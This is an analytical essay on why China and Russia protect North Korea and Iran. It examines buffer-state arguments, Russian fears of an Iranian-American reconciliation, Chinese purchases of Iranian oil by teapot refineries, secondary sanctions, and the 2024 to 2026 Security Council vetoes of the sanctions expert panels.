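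Nationalists called Shen a traitor. In a lecture that November he asked why criticising North Korea made someone a traitor when criticising South Korea did not. State media ignored the row, but the text stayed on his university's website, according to The New York Times' *Criticism of Beijing's North Korea Policy Comes From Unlikely Place* (2017). Shen took this as a sign that the government would now tolerate disagreement about North Korea. Beijing probably also found it useful to let Pyongyang see the criticism while relations were bad.

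China Policy's *Debating North Korea* (2017) describes the wider argument that autumn. Jia Qingguo, a dean at Peking University, proposed talks with the United States and South Korea about what to do in a North Korean crisis. Zhu Zhihua, a little-known scholar from Zhejiang, accused him of copying the Americans and suggested the authorities look into his political background. More substantially, Zhu argued that North Korea remained a valuable buffer and that the United States was the real threat. He added that if China cut off the oil, everyone would blame it for the chaos that followed. Li Dunqiu, a former government official for Korean affairs, thought abandoning the North would help Washington and endanger China.

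The disagreement apparently reached the leadership too. At a three-day meeting of the Party's top foreign policy group in 2009, some participants reportedly suggested cutting oil and food supplies to North Korea. The group rejected this for fear of destabilising the regime. Concern about losing a buffer adds to this fear of collapse but doesn't replace it.

### What missiles change

Jia's military argument was that modern warfare has made the strategic buffer obsolete. He is right about attacks from the air, since American submarines, bombers and missiles can reach Chinese cities without any soldiers in North Korea. The buffer also made no difference to the threat Beijing saw in THAAD, a missile defense system that the United States installed in South Korea in 2017. Beijing objected fiercely because it feared that the system could spy on China and weaken the Chinese nuclear deterrent.

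Distance still helps against ground troops, artillery and commandos. Few people expect an American army to invade Manchuria, but two armies facing each other across a river are more likely to fight by accident than two with a country between them. Jia himself seems to have given some weight to where American forces are. According to The Asan Forum's *Country Report* (2017), his questions for crisis talks included who would settle Korea's political status and whether THAAD would leave once the North Korean threat had gone. He was also careful about any suggestion that American troops might cross the 38th parallel again.

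The replies to Jia that China Policy collected are mostly about American intentions and don't really answer his point about technology. China's conduct elsewhere suggests that keeping American forces at a distance matters less to it than people assume. Beijing accepted their presence for years in Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan, which both border China, though those borders are thousands of kilometres from the Chinese capital and Korea is close to it. The territorial buffer is probably worth something to China, but not enough on its own to explain why Beijing would tolerate a nuclear-armed neighbour.

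### The remark about a pro-American Iran

In April 2015, as the nuclear deal neared completion, the Russian Middle East specialist Georgy Mirsky told the *Washington Post* that a few years earlier he had heard a Russian diplomat say, "A pro-American Iran is more dangerous for us than a nuclear Iran." Katz quotes the remark in *Russian Ambivalence About an Iranian Nuclear Agreement* and notes that Mirsky did not agree with it.

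The reasoning Mirsky reported is weak evidence of official policy, since it is one unnamed person's opinion, repeated years later. Accounts also differ on where that person worked. An English version of Mirsky's own article from the same month, quoted by the Washington Institute, says it was the "Ministry of Internal Affairs", which runs the police. This is probably a mistranslation of "Foreign Ministry", since the two ministries' Russian initials look much alike.

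Mark Katz, an American scholar of Russian foreign policy, wrote in Iran International in October 2025 that several Russian colleagues had told him the worst case for Russia was an Iranian-American rapprochement, not an Iranian bomb. They feared that Tehran would then need Moscow far less and might even work with Washington against it. Fyodor Lukyanov, a leading Russian foreign policy expert, said in 2015 that "a lot of people" in Moscow were asking why Russia should help Iran and the United States reconcile. They worried partly about losing business, but they also expected to lose influence.

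The most prominent accuser is Mohammad Javad Zarif, who negotiated the 2015 deal as Iran's foreign minister. He says that Russia tried to stop the deal from being finalised, and that Moscow wants Iran to avoid both normal relations with the world and direct confrontation. Sergei Lavrov, his Russian counterpart, says Russia always supported the deal. Zarif has firsthand knowledge of the talks, but the two men are on bad terms and Zarif has a deal to defend against critics at home. Katz believes him, and says he already suspected in 2015 that Moscow was trying to derail the talks. In his article from that year, Katz was more cautious. He reported Lukyanov's denial and concluded that Republicans in Washington, Israel and the Gulf monarchies might be better placed than Moscow to prevent a reconciliation.

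Lukyanov gave practical reasons why Russia would not block the deal. Russia did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons either, and obstructing something Tehran wanted would only damage relations with it. He also expected Iran to come to terms with the Americans sooner or later, whatever Moscow did. Russia's conduct at the time mostly fits this, since its diplomats helped work out the limits on Iran's uranium and the snapback procedure. *Russian-U.S. Dialogue on the Iranian Nuclear Program* (2021), from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, titles its chapter on 2011 to 2016 "Russia Facilitates Negotiations".

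The later record is mixed. Russia's demand for trade guarantees in March 2022 hindered efforts to revive the deal. In June 2025, Putin offered to mediate between Washington and Tehran, which led Meduza, in *Trump says Putin offered to broker a new U.S.-Iran nuclear deal* (2025), to question whether the Kremlin really wanted Iran free of American sanctions. The offer is weak evidence that it did, because a mediator can slow talks down or use them for its own gain. In February 2025, Lavrov reportedly advised the Iranians to bypass the Europeans and talk directly to Washington, which is harder to reconcile with Zarif's charge. PONARS Eurasia relays these reports but doesn't confirm them. It seems likely that many Russian officials dread a reconciliation, and that Moscow has been willing to profit from the hostility but only occasionally willing to work to prolong it.

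The diplomat's remark matters for the worked example, which assumed that the patron loses nothing when its client concedes. Suppose instead that a client which gives up its weapons always reconciles with Washington, and let D be how bad the patron thinks that would be. With C and N both at 100, the patron originally chose extreme pressure. If D is 150, its expected losses become 102.5 for mild pressure, 110 for heavy and 122.5 for extreme, so it chooses mild. Even without any special fear of collapse, it would rather live with the weapons than see the pressure succeed. The diplomat was in effect saying that D is larger than N. If only half of such concessions led to reconciliation, D would have to be above 200 to have the same effect.

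### Changing sides or gaining options

Iran could work with Washington without breaking with Moscow and Beijing, a possibility that those who fear a pro-American Iran overlook. Katz points out that Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and even Israel all cooperate with Washington while maintaining relations with Russia and China. Syria is an even better example, because Russian planes bombed Ahmed al-Sharaa's rebels until they took power in December 2024, yet as president he has dealt with Moscow as well as with Washington and Europe. A new Iranian government would have good reasons to do the same, if only because Russia would still be its neighbour across the Caspian.

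Even so, Russia could lose a lot. Iran puts up with a one-sided partnership because its quarrel with the United States leaves it few alternatives. If it had other partners to choose from, Moscow would have to offer more. Chatham House's *The Iran war exposes the limits of Russia's leverage* (2026) similarly argues that Russia, which has already lost its ally in Syria, would lose influence if Tehran came out of the present war weakened or had to accept a settlement on American terms.

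Iran's present rulers could make such a settlement themselves. A patron that cared only about their survival should welcome it, since it would make another American attack less likely, but one worried about Iran's alignment should dislike it. Fear of rapprochement is therefore a different motive from a wish to keep the regime in power, even though both lead Russia to oppose Western pressure on Tehran.

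A new leader does not necessarily change a country's alignment either. Katz thought in 2025 that Ali Khamenei's successor would more likely than not share his refusal to reconcile with the United States. Khamenei died at the start of the 2026 war, and by mid-November Iran and the United States still had no settlement. A complete change of regime might have a different result, but bombing a country seems unlikely to make it friendlier to the attacker.

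China had its own scare in 2018, when Trump and Kim announced that they would meet. It had just accepted the toughest sanctions of all and was on poor terms with Pyongyang. Kim then visited China three times in 100 days. Wang reports that Beijing moved away from pressing him even before the Singapore summit, and apparently increased its material support afterwards. Kim had also paused his nuclear and missile tests by then, which gave China another reason to ease the pressure. But Xi had never met Kim before 2018, and the sudden warmth looks more like fear of an American deal made without China than a reward for pausing the tests.

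### Whether the bomb defeats the purpose

North Korea is a poor buffer for China if its weapons bring US forces closer, and Chinese critics of North Korea say they have done so. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University calls THAAD, the US missile defense system deployed in South Korea, a direct result of the North Korean deadlock. *China's North Korean Liability*, from the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, also says that concern about the North led Seoul to accept the system.

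Traditionalists reply that the United States wants to contain China anyway and uses North Korea as an excuse. Shen agrees that it is an excuse but concludes that China should stop providing one, while Zhu Zhihua and his allies think China should stand by the North. They disagree over how much of the American presence would remain if the North no longer had the weapons.

Some of the American military presence in the region would clearly exist without North Korea's bomb. The US alliance with South Korea dates from 1953, long before the bomb. American troop numbers there fell from about 37,000 in 2004 to 28,500 in 2008, although North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in that period. The weapons seem to have had more effect on missile defence and on cooperation between Seoul and Tokyo, which have a bitter history and needed a reason to work together. So the bomb damages China's position,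 but China still has its territorial buffer because the American troops remain south of the 38th parallel.

A client's nuclear arsenal may damage the buffer of alignment more, because a client that can threaten its patron is less dependable. Wang argues that nuclear weapons have given Pyongyang much more bargaining power over Beijing, some of it close to extortion. Chu Shulong, of Tsinghua University, recalls that Vietnam was China's friend before the two went to war in 1979, and says that some Chinese worry about a repeat.

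This has become an argument for treating Kim better. Yan Xuetong, also of Tsinghua, said in 2017 that the only remaining choice was between a friendly nuclear North Korea and a hostile one. Quarrelling with Kim now would not weaken America's alliances, and it could leave China with an unfriendly neighbour that has dozens of warheads. The argument's weak point is its assumption that better treatment would keep Kim friendly for long.

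### Competition for Pyongyang

China also has to worry that a disgruntled Kim will turn to Moscow. His grandfather, Kim Il Sung, was very good at exploiting this worry, and Shen's history gives several examples.

In August 1956 opponents within the ruling party challenged Kim Il Sung, and he purged them. More than a dozen officials fled to China. The next month Beijing and Moscow sent a joint delegation to make him correct his mistakes. He pretended to agree, waited until both governments were busy with the uprisings in Poland and Hungary, and began mass arrests. Mao considered using the 400,000 Chinese soldiers still in North Korea to force the party to change course, but the Soviet Union would not cooperate. Mao instead apologised to Kim in November 1957 and withdrew the troops within a year.

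This case fits poorly with the idea that China must protect the Kims because North Korea is a buffer. Mao was ready to coerce Kim only a few years after fighting a war to save North Korea, partly because he thought Kim was about to leave the socialist camp. The attempt also failed even though China and the Soviet Union were still close allies, so friendship between patrons does not guarantee joint pressure.

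The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union greatly strengthened Kim Il Sung's position. In July 1961 he signed defence treaties with both. In April 1962, when China was facing trouble on almost every side, he asked it for territory. That October Mao gave him most of the crater lake on Mount Paektu and the mountain's highest peak, which mattered greatly to the Kim family's official legend. Kim began to criticise the Soviets, but after Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964 the new Soviet leaders offered large-scale military aid, and he promptly warmed to Moscow. At the same time he asked Beijing for more free economic aid and got it.

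The opposite happened when China and the Soviet Union reconciled. By 1990 the Soviet Union had recognised South Korea and had little interest in competing for Kim's favour. China warned Kim that it would not veto South Korea's entry to the United Nations, which he had opposed for years, and in May 1991 he agreed that both Koreas would join. The following year Beijing established relations with Seoul, ignoring his request to wait. Chinese pressure on North Korea could evidently work when Moscow was not competing for influence there. But the first nuclear crisis began within a year. Shen thinks that the loss of Soviet and Chinese protection and a sense of betrayal drove Pyongyang to seek nuclear weapons. The nuclear programme began before these events, but his account gives Beijing a reason to think that pressing a client hard can make proliferation worse.

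Shen concludes that North Korea has less room for manoeuvre when China and Russia are on good terms. This doesn't fit the present well, since Beijing and Moscow are close partners and Kim Jong Un is doing better than ever. The war in Ukraine probably explains the difference. Russia is courting Kim again because it wants his weapons and soldiers, and China needs Russia against the United States too much to object. Patricia Kim, in the exchange with Feltman and colleagues, says that Beijing is uneasy about Pyongyang's growing reliance on Russia but won't risk its relationship with Moscow by asking it to scale back those ties.

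If China withholds trade or fuel on its own, Russia can fill part of the gap and gain influence over Kim at China's expense. By being generous, China at least keeps some influence over him. Russia faces the same problem, because any restraint it showed would send Kim back to Beijing. Both might therefore prefer a smaller North Korean arsenal and still avoid being the first to press for one. They could solve this by acting together, but each would have to trust the other not to make a quiet deal with Kim.

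There is good evidence that such worries affect China. After Xi's visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, Ellen Kim of the Korea Economic Institute of America told The Korea Herald that Beijing had been avoiding steps that might provoke North Korea, for fear of losing influence to Moscow. That fear is one explanation for China's silence on denuclearisation. Andrew Yeo of Brookings had hoped that the same rivalry would push China to work with Washington on the North's weapons, but he became more doubtful after Xi appeared with Kim Jong Un and Putin at the Beijing parade of September 2025.

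The competition probably restrains Russia less than it restrains China. Moscow has little to lose if China regains some influence in Pyongyang, as long as the weapons keep coming, and China still matters far more to North Korea's economy. If the war in Ukraine ended and Russia stopped needing North Korean shells, Kim would no longer have a better offer from Moscow. China should then become more willing to press him if it had held back mainly because of Russia, but not if it had held back because it feared American troops on the Yalu.

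## Commercial ties as motive, lever and by-product

Russia pays for North Korea's shells, so its tie to Pyongyang is commercial as well as military. China buys a lot of oil from Iran, so its protection of Iran also looks commercial to many observers. But trade and protection can go together for three reasons. A patron may protect a regime because it profits from trading with it. It may trade with the regime, even at a loss, because the income keeps the regime in power. Or it may take over business that sanctions have made too risky for everyone else.

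A patron that mainly wants profit should lose interest in a client that can't pay, while one that trades to keep the regime alive should be most generous when the client can't pay. If a patron takes over other countries' business, it gains from the sanctions themselves, so it may want the client to stay isolated without caring much who governs it. Trade volume alone doesn't show which motive a patron has.

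### Iran's oil

China bought more than 80% of the oil that Iran shipped in 2025, according to data from the analytics firm Kpler in Deccan Herald's *Global Oil Trade*. OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), an April alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, puts the share at about 90%. China depends much less on this trade than Iran does. It bought an average of 1.38 million barrels a day from Iran in 2025, or 13.4% of its seaborne crude imports.

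Most of the buyers are "teapots", independent refineries clustered in Shandong province that have about a quarter of China's refining capacity. Their margins are thin and sometimes negative, and Erica Downs of Columbia University says that discounts on Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan oil allow them to survive (cited in McCarthy, Rebane and colleagues, 2026, *The shadowy network of Chinese oil refineries funding Iran*). China's big state oil companies have avoided Iranian crude since 2018 or 2019.

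Iranian oil still reaches China, though Chinese customs data have shown none since July 2022. Tankers pass the oil from ship to ship near the Singapore Strait with their tracking devices off, and traders relabel it as Malaysian or Indonesian.

Early in 2026, Chinese refiners were saving about $8 to $10 a barrel by buying Iranian oil instead of similar oil from Oman, or $4 to $5 billion a year at 2025 volumes. That is a lot of money for the teapots, but China as a whole might not lose anything if the sanctions ended. It imported 10.27 million barrels a day by sea in 2025, so each dollar off the world price would save it about $3.7 billion a year. If Iran's return to the open market lowered the price by a little over a dollar, China would recover the lost discount, although the teapots would be worse off and the gains would go to the state companies.

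The oil matters far more to Tehran than to Beijing. Muyu Xu, an analyst at Kpler, told McCarthy and colleagues that China's purchases of Iranian oil probably cost about $32.5 billion in 2025, of which Iran received maybe two-thirds after fees. On those figures, the people who moved and disguised the oil took about $11 billion, more than twice what the refiners saved.

This income helps keep the Iranian government in power, but the refiners don't seem to buy for that reason, since they take the largest discount they can get. Takeyh writes in *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program* that when UN sanctions returned in September 2025, Iranians feared China would demand an even larger discount. If Beijing's main aim were to prop up Tehran, it could have told its refiners to pay more. Beijing may still tolerate the trade partly because it helps Iran at no cost to the Chinese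 treasury.

The trade held up well in the first months of the war but had almost stopped by late 2026. In April Iranian oil briefly reached 18% of China's seaborne imports. In July and August China received only about 530,000 barrels a day of Iranian crude through the Strait of Hormuz, 48% below the pre-war level, according to The National's *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (2026). Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil as US blockade cuts off* reported that an American naval blockade had cut off nearly all of the supply by mid-November. The teapots were buying Iraqi oil at $11 to $13 a barrel above the Brent benchmark, whereas they had bought Iranian oil at $8 to $10 below it. China can evidently do without Iranian oil, though its small refineries pay much more for the replacement.

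### What Russia gains from Iran's isolation

Russia's business in Iran is mostly long-term projects. Smagin (2026), in *Russia's Investments in Iran At Risk, Regardless of War's Outcome*, reports that Russia has been the largest foreign investor there every year since 2022, with at least $4.2 billion invested, mostly in oil and gas. A Russian company is helping to develop at least five oilfields. The state company Rosatom was building the second phase of the Bushehr nuclear power station until the war began, when it suspended work and began evacuating its staff. In 2025 the two governments reached a preliminary $25 billion agreement on another nuclear plant, Hormoz.

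These projects give Moscow a reason to want the present government to survive. Smagin thinks almost any successor would want less to do with Russia, and that Moscow would probably lose everything it is building. But the projects are less valuable than they look. The Hormoz figure is the price of an unbuilt plant, and Iran owed an estimated 500 million euros on Bushehr alone. If the Islamic Republic survives the war, Smagin expects Russia to sell to it on credit or in return for political concessions and mineral rights. Such trade would serve mainly to sustain a client, and any profit would be far off and uncertain.

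During the Iranian protests of December 2025 and January 2026, Moscow said nothing in public for more than two weeks and backed the government only after the crackdown had succeeded. This doesn't suggest that it was desperate to protect its investments. But Iranian forces used newly supplied Russian armoured vehicles against the protesters, so Russia may have given more support than its public silence suggests.

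Russia also competes with Iran, which gives it a reason to want American sanctions to continue. Smagin (2025), in *What Would Russia Like From a New Iran Nuclear Deal?*, argues that lifting them is against Moscow's interest. Isolation makes Iran a dependable partner, because a country already under sanctions need not worry about the Western sanctions on Russia when it signs a long contract. Sanctions also keep Iranian oil from most buyers, so it does not compete with Russian oil. He thought Moscow would ideally like talks between Iran and the United States to continue indefinitely without a result, because a complete breakdown could lead to air strikes, which might destroy the Russian projects and send refugees towards Russia. The strikes began about two weeks after he wrote this.

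The best evidence for the argument about competition comes from Shandong, where the teapots buy from both countries. According to Bloomberg, the war and the blockade of Iran also pushed up the price of Russian oil, and by November sellers were asking $24 a barrel above Brent for ESPO, the main Russian grade from the Pacific coast. Corelli (2026), in *Diverse Russian Responses to U.S.–Israeli Airstrikes on Iran Reveal Elite Split*, found some Russian commentators predicting in the first week of the war that Russia would profit from higher prices and less Iranian competition. They saw a pro-Western government in Tehran as the main threat to those profits. Press commentary is weak evidence of what the Kremlin wants, but Russia did go on to profit as these commentators had predicted.

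The UN resolutions and the American sanctions on Iran affect Russia in opposite ways. The UN measures ban sales of heavy weapons to Iran but leave it free to sell oil, so they harm Russian arms exporters and do little for Russian oil companies. American sanctions help those oil companies by driving away Iran's customers. Russia can therefore be sincere in fighting the UN sanctions and still hope that the United States keeps its own.

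In the worked example, most of this gain counts toward D, Moscow's loss if the client reconciles with Washington. Commerce therefore gives Moscow a stronger reason to avoid a nuclear deal than to save the regime.

### Who profits at the North Korean border

North Korea is a much simpler case because the amounts are tiny for China. The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* gives Chinese customs figures of $2.74 billion for trade between the two countries in 2025 and $2.53 billion for the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 figure was 17.9% higher than a year earlier, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le commerce entre la Chine et la Corée du Nord* (2026). North Korea accounted for about 0.04% of China's total foreign trade over those ten months, which was $6.523 trillion according to Sputnik's *China's Foreign Trade Up 25.3% Y/Y to $6.523 Trillion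 in January-October* (2026).

The trade is vital to Pyongyang. China accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's recorded foreign trade in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). The share is so high mainly because China kept trading while other countries cut back. Japan had banned all trade with North Korea by 2009, and South Korea closed the industrial park the two Koreas ran together at Kaesong in 2016.

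The Chinese government protects North Korea even though the country matters little to China's economy, so profit can't explain the policy. Andrei Lankov, a Korea specialist at Kookmin University in Seoul, gives a better explanation in The National Interest's *What China Wants From North Korea*. He thinks Beijing supplies just enough aid to keep the North stable, so that ordinary people have corn gruel and the secret police have pork, but withholds more because it dislikes subsidising the nuclear programme.

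Customs figures can't show how large this aid is. North Korea bought nearly $2 billion of Chinese goods in the first ten months of 2026 and sold China about $530 million, but it may have covered some or all of the difference with its earnings from unrecorded exports, workers abroad, cryptocurrency theft and support for Russia's war.

Profit matters to people near the border. *북한 대중 교역 '수입 3위 하이난·수출 3위 산둥'…가발·시계 임가공 거래 주목* (함, 2026) uses customs data to show that two border provinces, Liaoning and Jilin, supplied about 80% of what North Korea bought from China in those ten months and bought more than 90% of what it sold there. Much of this trade is processing work. Firms in the two provinces sent North Korea about $121 million of human hair and related goods, mostly for making wigs, and bought back about $143 million of wigs and similar products. They also sent watch parts and bought back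 assembled movements. Even here, the trade is a small part of the economy. Liaoning's trade with North Korea was worth about $1.6 billion over the ten months, while the province's annual output is more than $400 billion.

Profit could therefore explain why particular traders and local officials ignore sanctions, but not why Beijing lets them. It may have been the only motive of the private Chinese firms that Kleine-Ahlbrandt found selling dual-use parts to North Korea.

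Beijing has also overruled these local interests when it wanted to. North Korea's exports fell 84% before the pandemic, from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $278 million in 2019 (the 2019 figure is from The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million*). The Chinese firms that had imported the coal, clothing and seafood lost their supply. Smuggling made up for some of the loss, but official trade still hasn't recovered, with exports of only $469 million in 2025.

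Little of Russia's business with North Korea is ordinary trade. The two countries opened a road bridge over the Tumen in September 2026, and satellite images show only a handful of vehicles on it. The large payments are for the war. Lowy Institute's *North Korea* (2026) estimates that Pyongyang has sent about 11,000 troops and cites reports that its help with the war has brought in between a fifth and two-fifths of its GDP. The GDP estimate is very rough, but even the lower figure would make Russia a major source of income for the regime. Moscow needs the shells and soldiers it is paying for, so it has a strong motive to keep Kim supplied while the war lasts and would have a much weaker one afterwards.

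### Secondary sanctions and the price of stopping

American sanctions ordinarily bind American people and companies. Secondary sanctions penalize firms in third countries that do business with the target, for example by cutting off their access to American banks. Washington can't order a refinery in Shandong to stop buying Iranian oil, but it can threaten to cut off the refinery's bank from dollars if the bank keeps serving the refinery. In October 2026 the Treasury warned that dealing with its latest targets "may risk the imposition of secondary sanctions on participating foreign financial institutions", according to The Siasat Daily's *US targets Dubai, Hong Kong networks in fresh Iran sanctions*.

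US sanctions on one refinery also deter other firms. When Washington blacklists a refinery, it cuts it off from the dollar system and exposes foreign firms that deal with it to penalties, as Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026) explains. Blacklisted refiners had trouble receiving crude and had to sell their products under different names, according to The Straits Times' *China's Commerce Ministry blocks US sanctions against five refineries*. After the United States listed three teapot refineries in 2025, several mid-sized ones bought less Iranian oil for fear of being listed too.

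A rough calculation shows why some refiners stopped buying and others carried on. A refinery that buys 100,000 barrels a day at a $9 discount saves about $330 million a year. If it puts the chance of being blacklisted at 10% a year (an invented figure), buying pays as long as a listing would cost it less than $3.3 billion. A listing might cost an independent "teapot" refinery that sells only inside China far less than that, but it could cost a state oil company that borrows, trades and invests worldwide far more. Downs says that the structure of China's oil industry lets independent firms take the risk while the state companies comply. Fortune (2026) adds that banks can settle the payments in yuan, which makes them harder for American officials to see.

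Beijing benefits from this division of labour and reacted when Washington threatened it. In April 2026 the Treasury listed Hengli Petrochemical, a much larger refiner than the teapots. On 2 May China's commerce ministry forbade people and companies in China to comply with the American sanctions on Hengli and four other refineries. It was the first such order under rules dating from 2021, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A Chinese bank now risks a fine and a lawsuit at home if it drops Hengli, and risks losing access to dollars if it doesn't. But companies can ask the ministry for an exemption, for instance if obeying the order would cause them exceptional hardship, so Beijing can defy Washington in public and still let its most exposed banks comply.

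Washington has held back too. Its new round of Iran sanctions in August 2026 spared Chinese banks, as The National reported, although Washington warned that countries doing business with Tehran could face secondary sanctions. Cutting a major Chinese bank off from the dollar would probably bring retaliation and damage American trade. Because the United States has not gone that far, nobody knows how much pressure would make Beijing end the purchases. The blockade doesn't show this either, since it stopped the oil at sea without Beijing's agreement.

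### When money and policy pulled apart

Russia apparently gave up good business in 2010 to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that it didn't rank commerce above nonproliferation. It had agreed in 2007 to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air defence system, for about $800 million. In September 2010, three months after the Security Council adopted resolution 1929, President Dmitry Medvedev banned the delivery. The resolution didn't clearly require this, because its ban on missile systems used a UN definition that leaves out most anti-aircraft missiles. Russia returned Iran's advance payment, and Iran later sued for about $4 billion.

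So Moscow was willing to lose the sale, but it's less clear that it did so to prevent an Iranian bomb. An S-300 can't help anyone build a nuclear weapon, though it could have protected Iran's nuclear sites from Israeli or American aircraft. Israel and the United States had both lobbied against the sale, and Medvedev was trying to improve relations with Washington. Vladimir Putin lifted the ban in April 2015, less than two weeks after Iran and the major powers had agreed the outline of the nuclear deal. Two explanations fit the timing equally well, and in both the contract came second to a political aim. Moscow may have been rewarding Iranian restraint, or it may have had less reason to do Washington a favour after Russia's relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine.

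China's cuts in oil purchases are weaker evidence that it puts policy before profit. Under an American law that took effect in 2012, foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil risked sanctions unless their home country significantly reduced its purchases. China's imports from Iran fell by about a fifth that year, partly because of a separate dispute over contract terms, and Washington granted it an exemption. China's state companies stopped buying Iranian oil after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. In both cases, China was protecting its much larger business with the rest of the world. The cuts show that there are limits to what Beijing will risk to keep money flowing to Tehran, but not that it gave up profit for nonproliferation.

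China's trade with the Gulf Arab states is the strongest evidence against the view that oil explains its support for Iran. Saudi Arabia sold China 1.62 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung's *China*, more than Iran did, and without needing to disguise the cargo. China's total trade with Saudi Arabia exceeded $100 billion in each year from 2022 to 2024. If trade determined China's policy, it should side with the Gulf monarchies, which fear an Iranian bomb. It sometimes favors them. In December 2022 Xi signed a joint statement with them calling for talks on three islands that Iran controls and the United Arab Emirates claims, and Tehran summoned the Chinese ambassador to complain.

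Usually, though, China has not had to choose between Iran and the Gulf states, since both want to sell it oil. The war has made it harder to avoid choosing. After the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, blockaded Saudi ships, the crude that China received through the Suez Canal and the Bab al-Mandeb strait fell from 2.62 million barrels a day in April to 940,000 in July. Yet in September China joined Russia in vetoing the renewal of the expert panel on Iran. The veto did little harm to the Gulf states, so Beijing may not have seen it as taking Iran's side against them. But China was already getting much less oil from Iran, and in October it voted against even putting Iran on the Security Council's agenda. It may be counting on the cheap oil to return after the war. If not, commerce explains little of why it kept protecting Tehran.

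## Protecting a client at the UN and defending it in war

A patron protects a client when it shields the client from resolutions, sanctions and monitors, as China did for Iran with its veto in September 2026. That veto put no Chinese soldiers at risk and stopped no trade. A patron defends a client when it fights for the client, or sends it weapons in wartime that the patron could use itself. China and Russia have repeatedly protected North Korea and Iran since 2024, but neither defended Iran when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

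### The votes of 2024 to 2026

The UN's panel of experts on North Korea needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024, 13 members of the Security Council voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia used its veto. Russia had offered to let the panel continue if the Council also agreed to review the sanctions every year. The sanctions stayed in force, but the veto ended 14 years of expert monitoring, as Britain's ambassador later complained, according to The National.

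Russia had its own reason to want the panel gone, since it was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine. A month after the veto, UN investigators told the Council that debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January was North Korean. Jennifer Locetta, an American diplomat, accuses Russia and China of weakening any panel whose reports could implicate Council members or their partners, and her examples include Yemen, Mali and the Central African Republic. If she is right, Russia cast the 2024 veto more to hide its own dealings than out of any fear for Kim Jong Un's government.

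On 26 September 2025 Russia and China tried to delay the return of UN sanctions on Iran with a draft resolution extending resolution 2231, and its sanctions relief, by six months to 18 April 2026. Only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so the draft failed without a veto. China's delegate said it was "not about picking sides", according to the UN record. Several opponents thought its conditions on Iran were too weak. Sierra Leone wanted dated steps to restore inspections and lower enrichment, and Denmark objected that the draft did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA. Stricter conditions might have won a few more votes, but the United States would probably have vetoed anything Iran could accept.

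On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the Iran panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members supported the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. In April, Russia and China had already rejected eight candidates the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel.

China vetoed the Iran panel but only abstained on the North Korea panel, which may not mean that it is more committed to Iran. Russia voted against both panels, and one veto is enough, so China's vote could not have changed either result. China also had a legal objection that it lacked in the North Korean case. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, said that the attempt to restore the sanctions was legally flawed and that forcing the issue would damage diplomacy and the Council's unity.

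These vetoes do not stop other governments from monitoring sanctions. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to report on the North Korea sanctions. The United States now wants a similar team for Iran. "Blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny," its ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a team can publish evidence, but China and Russia can dismiss its findings as partisan more easily than those of a UN panel.

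### Whether the sanctions on Iran are in force

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) say their snapback notice restored the old resolutions, and Britain says these bind every UN member. This matters for Iran because the 2015 deal let it enrich uranium within limits, while resolution 1737 requires it to suspend all enrichment, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* points out.

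A failed American attempt to use the same clause helps the E3's case somewhat. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Russia, China, Britain and France, rejected the attempt, mainly because the United States was no longer a participant. The E3 never withdrew, so that objection does not apply to them.

Russia, China and Iran argue that the E3 skipped most of the deal's dispute procedure and broke their own promises on trade and finance. Their joint letter quotes the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, which holds that a party that fails to meet its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. Sedehi thinks this works better as an argument about reciprocity and good faith than as an appeal to the clean hands doctrine. He adds that the deal's preamble commits the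 parties to carry it out in good faith, which suggests that they meant to be bound. This is his reply to the possible objection that the deal was only a political agreement and created no legal duties.

But if the duties were reciprocal, Iran's own breaches since 2019 also matter. Iran says the American withdrawal excused them, but its complaint in 2025 was against three governments that had stayed in the deal. It has to show that those governments failed so seriously that they lost the right to complain about its breaches.

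On the text alone, the E3's case seems stronger, although the unfinished dispute procedure is a real weakness. UN officials have acted on the E3's reading, and the sanctions committee's website lists the measures as restored. Russia wrote to the Secretary-General demanding that his staff remove the notice, arguing that they must not take sides. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council in October 2026 that it had no procedural basis even to discuss Iran's nuclear programme, because its work on the subject had ended a year earlier.

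The September veto is weak evidence of how much Moscow and Beijing care about the Iranian government's survival. If they sincerely believe that the sanctions have lapsed, they would oppose a panel to monitor them regardless. But according to The National, Nebenzya said a week before the veto that Russia "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", which sounds more like a political promise than a legal objection. Russia has no comparable legal excuse in North Korea's case, since it doesn't deny that the sanctions resolutions there are in force.

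### What Iran asked for

Accounts differ on what help Iran requested when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. Putin said during the war that Tehran had not asked Russia for weapons and had earlier shown little interest in cooperating on air defence. Iranian officials told Reuters anonymously that they had repeatedly called for support and felt let down by both Russia and China, according to CNA, an American research organisation.

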